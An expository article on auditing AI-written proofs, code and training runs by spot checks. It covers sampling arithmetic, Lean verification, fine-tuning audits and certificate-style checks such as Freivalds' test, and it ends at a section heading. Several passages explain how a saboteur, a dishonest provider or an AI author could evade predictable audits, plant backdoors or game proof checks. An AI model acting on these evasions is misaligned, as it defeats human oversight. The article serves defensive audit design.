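# Spot-checking long proofs, codebases and research reports written by AI

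## What a spot check is and what limits it

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and research reports that are too long for any person to read in full. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines of code, and a fuller account by Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems plus about 533,000 smaller supporting results. Just reading it at one line per second, forty hours a week, would take about 90 weeks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November is 17 million lines long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such proofs used to take much longer to produce. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates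 that the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about 500,000 lines, took some 20 work-years.

Shorter pieces cause the same trouble when they come in bulk. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on one day in October 2026, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). In software, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year the code in a typical change submitted by a person grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). A company that sells AI code review paid for that survey,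 but *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data on more than 100,000 developers. AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% and the number of releases by only 30%, a gap the paper attributes to human bottlenecks in general.

A spot check is an audit that examines only part of an artifact and draws a conclusion about the whole. The artifact may be a proof, a codebase, or a research project with its report, code and logs. In a full review, a competent reader checks every part of it. Organisations can insist on full review, but *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that this limits the output of their AI agents to what people can read. Financial auditors routinely use spot checks. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items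 in an account in order to evaluate the account.

A spot check can be random or targeted. In a targeted check, the auditor picks the parts where an error is most likely or would matter most. Errors matter most in the critical steps, whose failure would overturn the artifact's main conclusion. The reader can be a human or a checker model, which is an AI model used to look for faults in an artifact.

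### Honest errors and sabotage

The value of a spot check depends on how the flaws got there. An honest error is unintentional, and its location does not depend on where the auditor looks. Sabotage is a flaw that an author inserts on purpose and wants the auditor to miss.

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 files and the auditor has time for 50. If the auditor always opens the 50 largest, the auditor will still find accidental errors, perhaps more often than in a random 50, since large files have more room for mistakes. But a saboteur who knows this can put a flaw in a small file, where the auditor will never look. If the auditor chooses the 50 at random, the saboteur can't predict which files will be skipped, though the auditor will still miss a flaw confined to one file 19 times in 20.

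Honest errors tend to collect where the work is hard or tedious, so an auditor can learn from past mistakes where to look. A saboteur can learn from the same record where auditors will look, and can also disguise the flaw so that an auditor who opens the right file still misses it. Accountants know this problem as the difference between error and fraud. In *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud*, Willoughby explains that under the international standard, fraud is considered harder to detect than error because it may involve careful schemes to conceal it, such as forgery, and harder still when several people collude.

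AI authors also produce a kind of flaw that fits neither description well. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, observe that a language model may have no aim to deceive and will still find workarounds that make an unsound proof pass the software's check. Nobody planned such a flaw, but it lies where the check does not reach, because a search for anything that passes tends to end there, and for an auditor it has the same effect as sabotage. Lean is the proof-checking software most popular with mathematicians. Its official manual, The Lean Language Reference, likewise separates honest from malicious proofs in *Validating a Lean Proof* and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

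### Why one error can outweigh a hundred

Some errors in a long piece of technical work invalidate the whole result, while others do little harm. For example, a 300-page proof might include on page 40 a lemma (a small result for later use) that if a whole number n divides the product of a and b, then n divides a or n divides b. This is true when n is prime, but not when n = 6, since 6 divides 4 × 9 = 36 and divides neither 4 nor 9. If the main argument applies the lemma to numbers that are not prime, the theorem is unproved even if the remaining 260 pages contain no other mistakes.

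A hypothetical photo-album program of 50,000 lines might have a hundred bad lines in the code that exports albums to an old file format. Exported captions would be misaligned and some dates would be wrong, but people would go on using the program, and many would never notice. A single bad line in the program's password check, however, could let anyone in. Code therefore has critical steps too, but a smaller share of it is critical.

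A proof can fail because of a single gap. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that two months into an intensive effort to verify it, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to get around. But some errors don't affect the final result. Claude proved about 30,300 theorems while working on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them, so a mistake in one of the other 800 would not have affected the proof.

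This limits what a sample can establish. An auditor who reads a random 1% of the photo-album program and finds few faults learns a lot about how well the program will work. But a random 1% of the 300-page proof is only three pages, and will probably not include page 40.

### Five ways to avoid reading everything

Auditors have five broad strategies, and they often combine them.

In random sampling, auditors pick parts at random and infer the state of the rest from what they find there. They need no theory about where errors lie, and the author cannot predict which parts they will check.

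An auditor can also read only the definitions and the critical steps. This targeted check relies on the auditor knowing which steps are critical. Similarly, Meta uses a statistical model to score each code change for its risk of causing a failure in live service, and sends the riskier changes to human reviewers.

Sometimes the author can write the work so that a few checks are enough to test it. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Cryptographers call such short, easily checked evidence a certificate.

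For software, the auditor can compare the artifact with a trusted implementation, a second program that does the same job. The auditor runs both on the same inputs and looks for an explanation of any difference in output. Amazon does this for Cedar, its language for access rules. Freer and Subramanian describe 100 million tests a night that compare a 1,700-line model with the 15,700-line production program. Nobody has to read the larger program, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to generate.

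Last, the auditor can give the artifact to a checker model, which can read all of it. The audit then depends on how reliable the checker is. *Beyond Code Generation* also asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

### How a proof assistant works

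In mathematics, a computer can do much of the full review. People or AI models write proofs as code in a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, that checks every step. The auditor's remaining work is small but easy to get wrong.

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, which is the theorem's claim written in Lean's language, and a proof, which is a construction meant to establish that claim. The statement and the definitions it uses together make up the formal statement. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with the simplest case, where the statement is 1 + 1 = 2 and the proof is a single command to compute both sides and check that they agree. Harder proofs chain thousands of such steps.

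The kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines. The proof can come from an unreliable human, search program or language model, because the kernel should reject any bad step. An auditor of the Fermat proof can therefore trust 8,000 lines that many people have studied and leave most of the 13 million lines unread.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published, with AI help, a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check, which Lean's developers fixed within about an hour of the report. A week-old version of an independent kernel also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026,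 *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them has a computer-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. A false proof would now have to get through several programs with different weaknesses.

Every proof rests on axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. Authors can add others, but a false one can make anything provable, so The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* advises caution and notes that Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on. This tracking also exposes unfinished work. An author who cannot yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will continue as if the step were proved. Lean's editor can show tick marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry". But Lean records each "sorry" as an extra axiom, and one short command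 lists all the axioms behind a theorem. If the list has only the standard three, the theorem doesn't depend on any "sorry", even if it builds on millions of lines of code.

None of this tests whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. Someone would soon notice that mistake, because a false statement can't be proved. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. LambdaClass gives the example of a sorting program formally proved to return a list as long as its input. A program that returned the list unchanged would also meet that requirement.

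Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, reduces this risk. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, and human experts review what goes in. If a statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, the auditor may have just a few lines to read. If it needs new definitions, the auditor has to read those too. According to Xena, the file that states the theorem in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 are essential definitions.

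When a paper accompanies the Lean code, the written proof may also be wrong even if the code proves the formal theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it passes.

### How to read a detection score

The kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. Verdicts from human auditors and checker models are less certain, and often take the form of a score for how suspicious each artifact looks. To test how accurate these scores are, experimenters plant flaws in artifacts so that they know the right answers.

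A common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the auditor rates a random flawed artifact as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose an auditor gives three flawed proofs suspicion scores of 9, 6 and 4, and four sound ones 7, 3, 2 and 1. The flawed proof has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a flawed and a sound proof, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

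That figure describes the ranking, but the auditor must still choose a threshold for flagging proofs. If the auditor flags every proof that scores 4 or more, this catches all three flawed proofs but also flags one sound one. The false-positive rate, the share of sound artifacts that get flagged, is then one in four. Raising the threshold to 8 avoids flagging the sound proof but misses two of the flawed ones.

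What a flag means also depends on the base rate, the share of artifacts that are in fact flawed or sabotaged before any audit. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of bad artifacts the check catches, and f for the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

A check might catch 80% of sabotage and have a 10% false-positive rate. In an experiment where half the artifacts carry a planted flaw, 89% of its flags would be correct. In 1,000 real projects, 10 of them sabotaged, the same check would flag 8 sabotaged projects and 99 sound ones. Only about one flag in thirteen would be correct, and someone would have to investigate all 107.

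Meta's risk score shows how an organisation might accept this limit. Adams and colleagues give the example of tuning it to flag 10% of code changes and catch 60% of those that would cause an incident. If 5 changes in 1,000 would cause an incident (an invented figure), reviewers would look at 100 changes to find 3, and the other 2 would go out among the 900 that weren't flagged. That is reasonable when engineers can undo a bad change after an incident, but much less so if either of the 2 is sabotage whose damage cannot be undone.

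## Random sampling with a limited number of checks

An auditor who picks parts at random can calculate the chance of catching a flaw by simple counting. AI training is a good test case because a training run is a long chain of calculations that a computer can repeat piece by piece.

Many companies pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on their own data. They often can't inspect the result because the provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret. A dishonest provider could skip half the training and charge for all of it, start from a cheaper model, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular phrase sets off. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets customers have randomly chosen pieces of the training job re-run afterwards. They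 can do the same for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests.

### Cutting a training run into blocks

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each training step, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the layers, measures how wrong the outputs are, and passes corrections back to adjust the weights. AFTUNE treats the training run as a grid, with layers on one axis and steps on the other, and divides it into rectangular blocks. A block might cover 4 neighboring layers over 8 consecutive steps.

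The numbers entering a block determine everything inside it, so the provider only has to record the numbers at the block's edges. The provider sends the customer a hash of each record, which is a short fingerprint that would change if the data changed. Once the customer has the hashes, the provider is committed to one version of the run.

The customer then chooses some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the provider's processor that the provider can't tamper with, loads each block. It confirms that the recorded numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The customer learns whether each block passed but never sees the weights.

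The check can rely on hashes supplied by the suspected provider because each block's output is the next block's input. If the provider invents a convenient input for one block, it has to account for that input in the neighboring block. The chain ends at the customer's own data and at a hash of the original model, which the provider published before the contract existed. A forged run must therefore contain at least one block whose output doesn't follow from its input.

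For Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model with 32 layers, recording blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps added 21% to the training time. With recording, training on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds, and re-running one block in the trusted environment took 48 seconds. This short run has more than 100 blocks, so checking them all one after another would take over an hour and a half. The customer can spread the work over several machines but must still pay for it, and real training runs are much longer.

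### The chance of missing every bad block

Suppose a run has N blocks, k of them bad, and the customer checks a random share π of them, which comes to n = πN blocks. The audit fails if all n come from the N − k good blocks. Every set of n blocks is equally likely, so the chance of this is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 blocks, 2 of them bad, and 3 checks, there are 120 possible samples and 56 of them avoid both bad blocks. The audit then misses 47% of the time.

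There is a simpler formula that is nearly as good. Each bad block has a chance π of landing in the sample and a chance 1 − π of escaping. If the bad blocks escaped independently of one another, all k would escape with probability (1 − π)^k, so the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − π)^k.

They aren't quite independent. If one bad block has escaped, all n checks fell on the other N − 1 blocks, which makes the next bad block slightly more likely to be caught. The approximation therefore slightly understates the chance of detection. In the example with 10 blocks, it gives a 49% chance of a miss instead of 47%. In an example from Jin and colleagues with 1,000 blocks, 100 of them bad, and 10 checks, the exact formula gives a 65% chance of detection and the approximation gives 63%.

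The same arithmetic applies to a proof, with steps in place of blocks, if the auditor recognizes a false step on reading it. The table is for a proof of 1,000 steps. The middle column uses the approximation, and the last column uses the exact formula.

| False steps out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks (5%) hit at least one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 |
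| 20 | 64% | 138 |
| 5 | 23% | 450 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |

A sample that works well against a careless author is almost useless against a single error. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to N/k, where N is the number of parts and k is the number of bad ones, so to find one of a few bad parts, an auditor has to check most of the artifact. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies this to a compressed copy of a language model with 7 billion weights, which divides into about 27 million units. If an attacker has altered only one unit, the auditor needs nearly 26 million checks for a 95% chance of finding it, and might as well rebuild the whole file and compare the two versions.

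AFTUNE is more likely to catch a cheating provider when the cheating corrupts more blocks. Skipping a quarter of the training steps corrupts a quarter of all blocks, and on the Llama model a random 5% sample would catch this 87% of the time. A change to a tenth of the weights at a single step can fit inside one block, in which case a customer who checks half of all blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it.

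Jin and colleagues therefore advise customers to work out the smallest cheat that would benefit the provider. Swapping a few layers for cheaper ones saves little money, so a customer worried only about cost-cutting can assume that k is fairly large. International nuclear inspectors reason similarly. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. A proof has no such minimum, because one false step can invalidate it. Some proofs can be rewritten so that a single error shows up almost everywhere, but ordinary proofs don't have this property.

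### What a clean sample proves

An auditor usually doesn't know k, and wants to know what to conclude from a sample with no faults. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons who report operations without a single complication a rule that statisticians call the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

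If a share r of all steps is false, the probability that n randomly chosen steps are all sound is (1 − r)^n. This equals 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no false steps would occur less than one time in twenty.

Suppose an auditor reads 300 random steps of a 30,000-step proof and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but the proof could still contain nearly 300 false steps.

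Conveniently, the rule doesn't depend on the size of the whole. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this to audit AI services that answer billions of requests a day. In its example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each check detects a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. A random check therefore exposes the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. About 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it, whether it answers a million requests or a trillion.

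But this only helps when the number of bad items grows with the total. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider a hypothetical case where that number is fixed. A reviewer checks 5 random claims in an AI-written text and accepts the text if all 5 are true. An unreliable text contains exactly two false claims, so it passes 22% of the time if it has 10 claims in total and 88% of the time if it has 80.

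They then ask how much a pass should reassure the reviewer. Write p for the chance that a text is reliable before any check, and q for the chance that an unreliable text passes. Since a reliable text always passes, the chance that a text is reliable given that it passed is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If half of all texts are reliable, passing raises the chance that a text is reliable from 50% to 82% for a text of 10 claims, but only to 53% for one of 80. The longer text is also more likely to pass, so an author could exploit this by padding a report with true statements. The reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims to get back to 80%. If the number of false claims instead grows with the length of the text, staying at a fifth of the total, the chance after a pass falls only from 82% to 76%.

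Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on artificial texts assembled from fact-checking datasets with known answers. This tests the arithmetic but assumes that a reviewer who looks at a false claim always recognizes it. According to the PCAOB standard on audit sampling, however, an auditor can examine every document and still miss a misstatement in one of them. The standard also notes that a sample of recorded items can't reveal items that nobody recorded. If an AI system runs forty experiments and logs the best ten, an auditor who samples the log won't find the other thirty.

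AFTUNE has a version of the recognition problem because different processors round numbers differently, so the customer has to tolerate small discrepancies. In tests of inference with bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, the rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate tampering. With float32, a more precise format, there was a clear gap between rounding errors and the discrepancies caused by tampering.

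An auditor may miss a bad part even when checking it, so let d be the chance that they recognize it. Each bad part is then caught with probability πd, and the chance of catching at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − πd)^k. With 5% sampling (π = 0.05) and 60 bad parts (k = 60), an auditor who recognizes half of the bad parts they check has a 78% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% for an auditor who recognizes all of them.

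### Why the draw has to come last

A saboteur can avoid the parts that a fixed plan checks, but a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any single flaw, wherever it is. That guarantee holds only if the author has to finish the work before learning which parts were drawn. In AFTUNE, the customer can wait to start checking until training ends, when the provider has already handed over all the hashes. The customer can also start earlier, but then the provider can see how often the trusted environment runs and which blocks it loads, and can move its tampering to blocks that seem less likely to be checked. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting where possible.

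It also matters where the random numbers come from. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes an audit in which an AI service seals a record of how it computed an answer and then has to prove that randomly chosen chunks of the computation are correct. The simplest method is to calculate the draw from the sealed record, so that nobody has to send a random number. But a dishonest service could then keep forging records until it got one whose draw didn't expose the forgery. On GPT-2, a small, old language model, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if the audit catches 95% of forgeries, the service would need only about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second at that speed.

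Lim and Yong propose taking the random number from the auditor or from a public source that publishes it after the service has sealed the record. The service must also be limited to one record per request, since otherwise it could seal a thousand and submit one that happens to pass the sampled checks. An auditor of AI-written code can follow the same procedure with little effort by saving a hash of the finished code before drawing the files to check.

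Repeated audits help if the author keeps cheating in the same way. In Lim and Yong's largest test, on a model with 70 billion weights, the auditor checks 3 of 161 chunks, so a single bad chunk has a 1.9% chance of being drawn. Over 160 independent audits of the same corruption, the chance of catching it rises to 95%. But if the service falsifies only one answer, the auditor has a single 1.9% chance of catching it.

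Jin and colleagues argue that even a modest chance of detection will deter a provider, because being caught once would destroy its customers' trust. This seems right for a company that wants to stay in business. But the threat of detection doesn't prevent honest errors, because the author didn't choose to make them.

### When to weight the sample

An auditor who knows something about where flaws are likely can make more of the checks there. Suppose 100 steps of the 1,000-step proof look difficult, and the auditor draws all 50 checks from those. The auditor then has a 50% chance of catching a single false step among the 100, but no chance of catching one elsewhere. This beats the 5% chance from an even draw if there is more than a 10% chance that the error is among the difficult steps, which is often a reasonable assumption for honest errors.

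The plan is bad against a saboteur who knows it, because the saboteur will put the false step among the other 900. The chances of checking each step must add up to 50, so the auditor can't raise the chance for some steps without lowering it for others. Spreading the chances evenly leaves no step that is less likely to be checked than the rest.

Weighting the sample toward certain parts is safe when the flaw can only appear in those parts. If a provider secretly swaps some of the customer's training examples for malicious ones, the swap has to show up in the blocks where data enters the model, even if the provider knows which blocks will be checked most. In one of Jin and colleagues' calculations, the provider poisons 10% of the examples. Checking a uniformly random 20% of all blocks catches this 36% of the time. Half as many checks, all on input blocks, catch it 98% of the time because they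 cover most of the input blocks. But the provider could switch to a different attack, such as altering the model's weights in a middle layer, which checks on input blocks alone would never find.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured both the gain and the loss from weighting. Their system also audits fine-tuning, but uses signals that training produces anyway, such as how much the weights changed at each step. It ranks the steps by how unusual these signals are, then draws about 80% of its checks from the top 15% and the rest from the remaining steps.

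They tampered with five steps in each of six 200-step training runs. In three of the runs, they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Three of the five altered steps were in the top 15% of the ranking in each of these runs, and the auditor needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of checking an altered step, compared with 74 when every step was equally likely to be drawn. In the other three runs, they skipped the weight update at five steps. The ranking mostly failed to identify these steps, and the auditor needed 92, 33 and 92 checks for the same 90% chance.

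In experiments on a smaller model, weighting cut audit time by 49% when five steps had the wrong learning rate and by 67% when ten did, but lengthened it by 38% when the provider had skipped five updates. Xia and colleagues knew which steps they had altered and used that to set the number of checks, but a real auditor wouldn't have that knowledge.

The provider also writes the signals and can falsify them. In one test, the provider reported that a step had not changed the weights, but a re-run showed a change of 0.085. The audit rejected the run, but it caught the false report only because it happened to select that step. A provider who makes every tampered step look ordinary will keep them all out of the top 15%, where most of the checks go.

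Financial auditors combine targeted checks with sampling. Under the PCAOB sampling standard, they examine every item that is too important to leave to chance, then select from the rest so that any item could be chosen. PCAOB's *AS 2301*, on responding to the risk of misstatement, adds that the choice of procedures should be partly unpredictable, for example by testing some items with smaller amounts than usual or arriving unannounced. For a long proof, a checker would read all the definitions and critical steps, then a random selection of the remaining steps. The random selection protects against sabotage and against the checker misjudging which steps are critical, although a small selection protects only a little.

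### How much checking is worth the time

So far the number of checks has been fixed in advance. In practice, a reviewer often decides when to stop based on how reliable they think the author is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of this.

A draft contains one error that matters with probability q, and otherwise none. If there is an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the reviewer has already looked. The chance of still having missed it after V minutes is then e^(−V/κ). An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that the reviewer misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later.

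An extra minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The chance of finding an error in the next minute is about q × e^(−V/κ) / κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Setting the product equal to 1 gives the best time to stop:

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R).

If q is below q₀, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the author errs in 10% of them, but less than one minute if the author errs in only 1%.

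In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The better author saves the reviewer about 11 minutes, but the finished work is no more accurate. Lijo finds that this exact result does not hold under other assumptions about how searching works.

A more robust result is that reviewers who trust the author too much check no more than they should, and let through at least as many errors as they would if they judged it correctly, whatever the pattern of searching. If the reviewer in the example believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, checking takes 11 or 12 minutes less per draft, but ten times as many errors get through. After counting the time those errors take up later, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Believing that the author is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

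### An AI reviewer with nine lookups

Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short financial briefs, each giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending in June 2026. The companies filed these accounts after the model's training data was collected, so that data couldn't have included the figures.

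Each brief was either correct or contained one planted flaw, such as a figure from an earlier period, a figure belonging to another company, or two swapped digits. The reviewer had a lookup tool that showed one line of one company's accounts, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was better than checking nothing if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contained an error.

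Lijo first fixed the number of lookups, using 25 flawed briefs for each setting. The reviewer caught 32% of the flaws with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single lookup at a random line would have exposed the flaw only 15% of the time, so the reviewer had some idea of where to look. Some flaws leave traces in the brief itself. For instance, a figure taken from another company appears twice in the brief, and the reviewer caught this kind of flaw most often. The one-lookup result rests on only 8 successes in 25 attempts, though, so the size of the advantage over random lookups is uncertain.

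Next, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. In 96% of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model of checking predicts, but only because the reviewer checked everything in more reviews and nothing in fewer.

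A single lookup would sometimes have been better than checking everything or nothing. At an error rate of 5%, checking nothing loses 30 minutes on average (5% of 600), and checking everything takes 27. One lookup takes 3 minutes and catches 32% of the errors, which brings the expected total to about 23 minutes. By not choosing it, the reviewer lost an average of about 4 minutes per brief at a 5% error rate and less than one at 2%.

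Misleading the reviewer about the error rate did far more damage. Lijo gave it 40 briefs, 30% of which were flawed, and said that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of them, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate for the same briefs, none went out with a wrong figure. In the experiment's units, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in missed errors.

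Adding an instruction to treat claims about the author's track record as unverified did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked at a line that exposed a flaw. All 16 errors that got through were in briefs where it had never looked at such a line. In the terms used earlier, d was 1, so the missed errors were entirely due to π. This suggests that whoever sets up such a review should fix the number of checks, and perhaps choose the lines at random, instead of leaving both to the reviewer. If both are left to the reviewer, an AI author that wanted to pass the audit could do so just by describing itself as reliable.

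The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and the flaws were easy to confirm once the reviewer was looking at the right line. A false step in a proof can be much harder to recognize. Lijo had also hoped to compare the planted flaws with natural ones, but Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted the briefs, made no mistakes in 140 of them. By the rule of three, its error rate on this task is probably below 2.1%, though the true limit is somewhat higher because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of accounts. The 2.1% figure is below the 4.5% error rate at which checking every line becomes worthwhile. About 67 briefs without mistakes would have been enough to show that the rate is probably below 4.5%, if the briefs had been independent and someone had checked them all in full.

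## Proofs and answers built so that a few checks suffice

An auditor who checks a random sample of the parts will usually miss a single error. For some kinds of work, though, the auditor can run a check that depends on every part, so one error anywhere is likely to change the result.

### One random vector against a million entries

The simplest example is a test for matrix multiplication named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table with a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so the whole product takes a billion. Suppose an untrusted program returns a table C as the product AB, but one entry is wrong. An auditor who recalculates 20 random entries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the error.

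In Freivalds' test, the auditor flips a coin 1,000 times to get a vector r of zeros and ones. The auditor multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. Each of the three products takes a million multiplications, so the whole test takes three million.

The test is easy to do by hand on small tables. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If r is (1, 1), then B times r is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and A times that is (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). C times r is (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94). The second numbers differ, so the auditor knows C is wrong without calculating AB. The vector (0, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it because they multiply the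 wrong entry by zero.

In general, a random vector r exposes a wrong table at least half the time. To see why, let D be the table of errors, AB − C, and pick a row of D with a nonzero entry d in position j. The test checks whether D times r is zero. In the chosen row, this product is d times the j-th coin flip, plus terms that depend only on the other flips. Whatever the other flips are, the two possible values of the j-th flip give results that differ by d, so at most one of them is zero.

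Checking with twenty independent vectors therefore misses a wrong table less than one time in a million, and takes 60 million multiplications. With the same effort, the auditor could recalculate 60,000 entries, which would find a single error only 6% of the time. As with random sampling, the auditor must draw the vectors after the program has returned C, since a program with access to them could produce errors that cancel out.

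These odds assume that the auditor does the arithmetic correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a human checker who sometimes makes mistakes and rejects a claim after one failed check. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives the checker another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the checker gets each check right 98% of the time (an invented figure), a correct product passes 5 checks 90% of the time and 20 checks only 67% of the time.

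### Spreading one error over the whole record

Freivalds' test relies on the structure of multiplication. For other work, the author can add similar structure by encoding a record of it as a polynomial, an expression such as x² + 3x + 1. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power of x. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d values of x. For example, x² and 2x + 3 agree only at x = −1 and x = 3.

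Suppose the record is a list of 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less takes those values at x = 1, 2, …, 1,000. The author evaluates it at every whole number from 1 to a million and hands over the longer list. Changing any of the original numbers gives a different polynomial, which agrees with the old one in at most 999 places. The two long lists therefore differ in more than 99.9% of places, so checking one place at random will almost always tell them apart.

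The price is length, since the new list is 1,000 times as long as the old one. A list of 2,000 values would be only twice as long, but two such lists could agree in almost half of their places. (In practice, computers keep only the remainder after dividing each number by a fixed prime, which stops the values from growing enormous.)

So far this only shows whether two lists are the same. The auditor wants to know whether every step in the record follows the rules, and the author can turn the rules into polynomials too. Suppose each number in the list should be twice the one before it. If f is the polynomial through the list, then g(x) = f(x + 1) − 2f(x) should equal 0 at x = 1, 2, …, 999. A polynomial that is zero at all those points must be a multiple of

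Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − 999).

The author therefore also supplies a polynomial h for which g = Z × h. If even one of the 999 steps is wrong, no such h exists, and g and Z × h differ at almost every point whatever polynomial the author supplies. To test all 999 steps, the auditor picks a random x, looks up the three values f(x), f(x + 1) and h(x), calculates Z(x), and checks whether the equation holds.

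A dishonest author could fill the tables with numbers that don't come from any low-degree polynomial, so complete schemes include a test for this. The test also takes only a few random lookups.

### The PCP theorem

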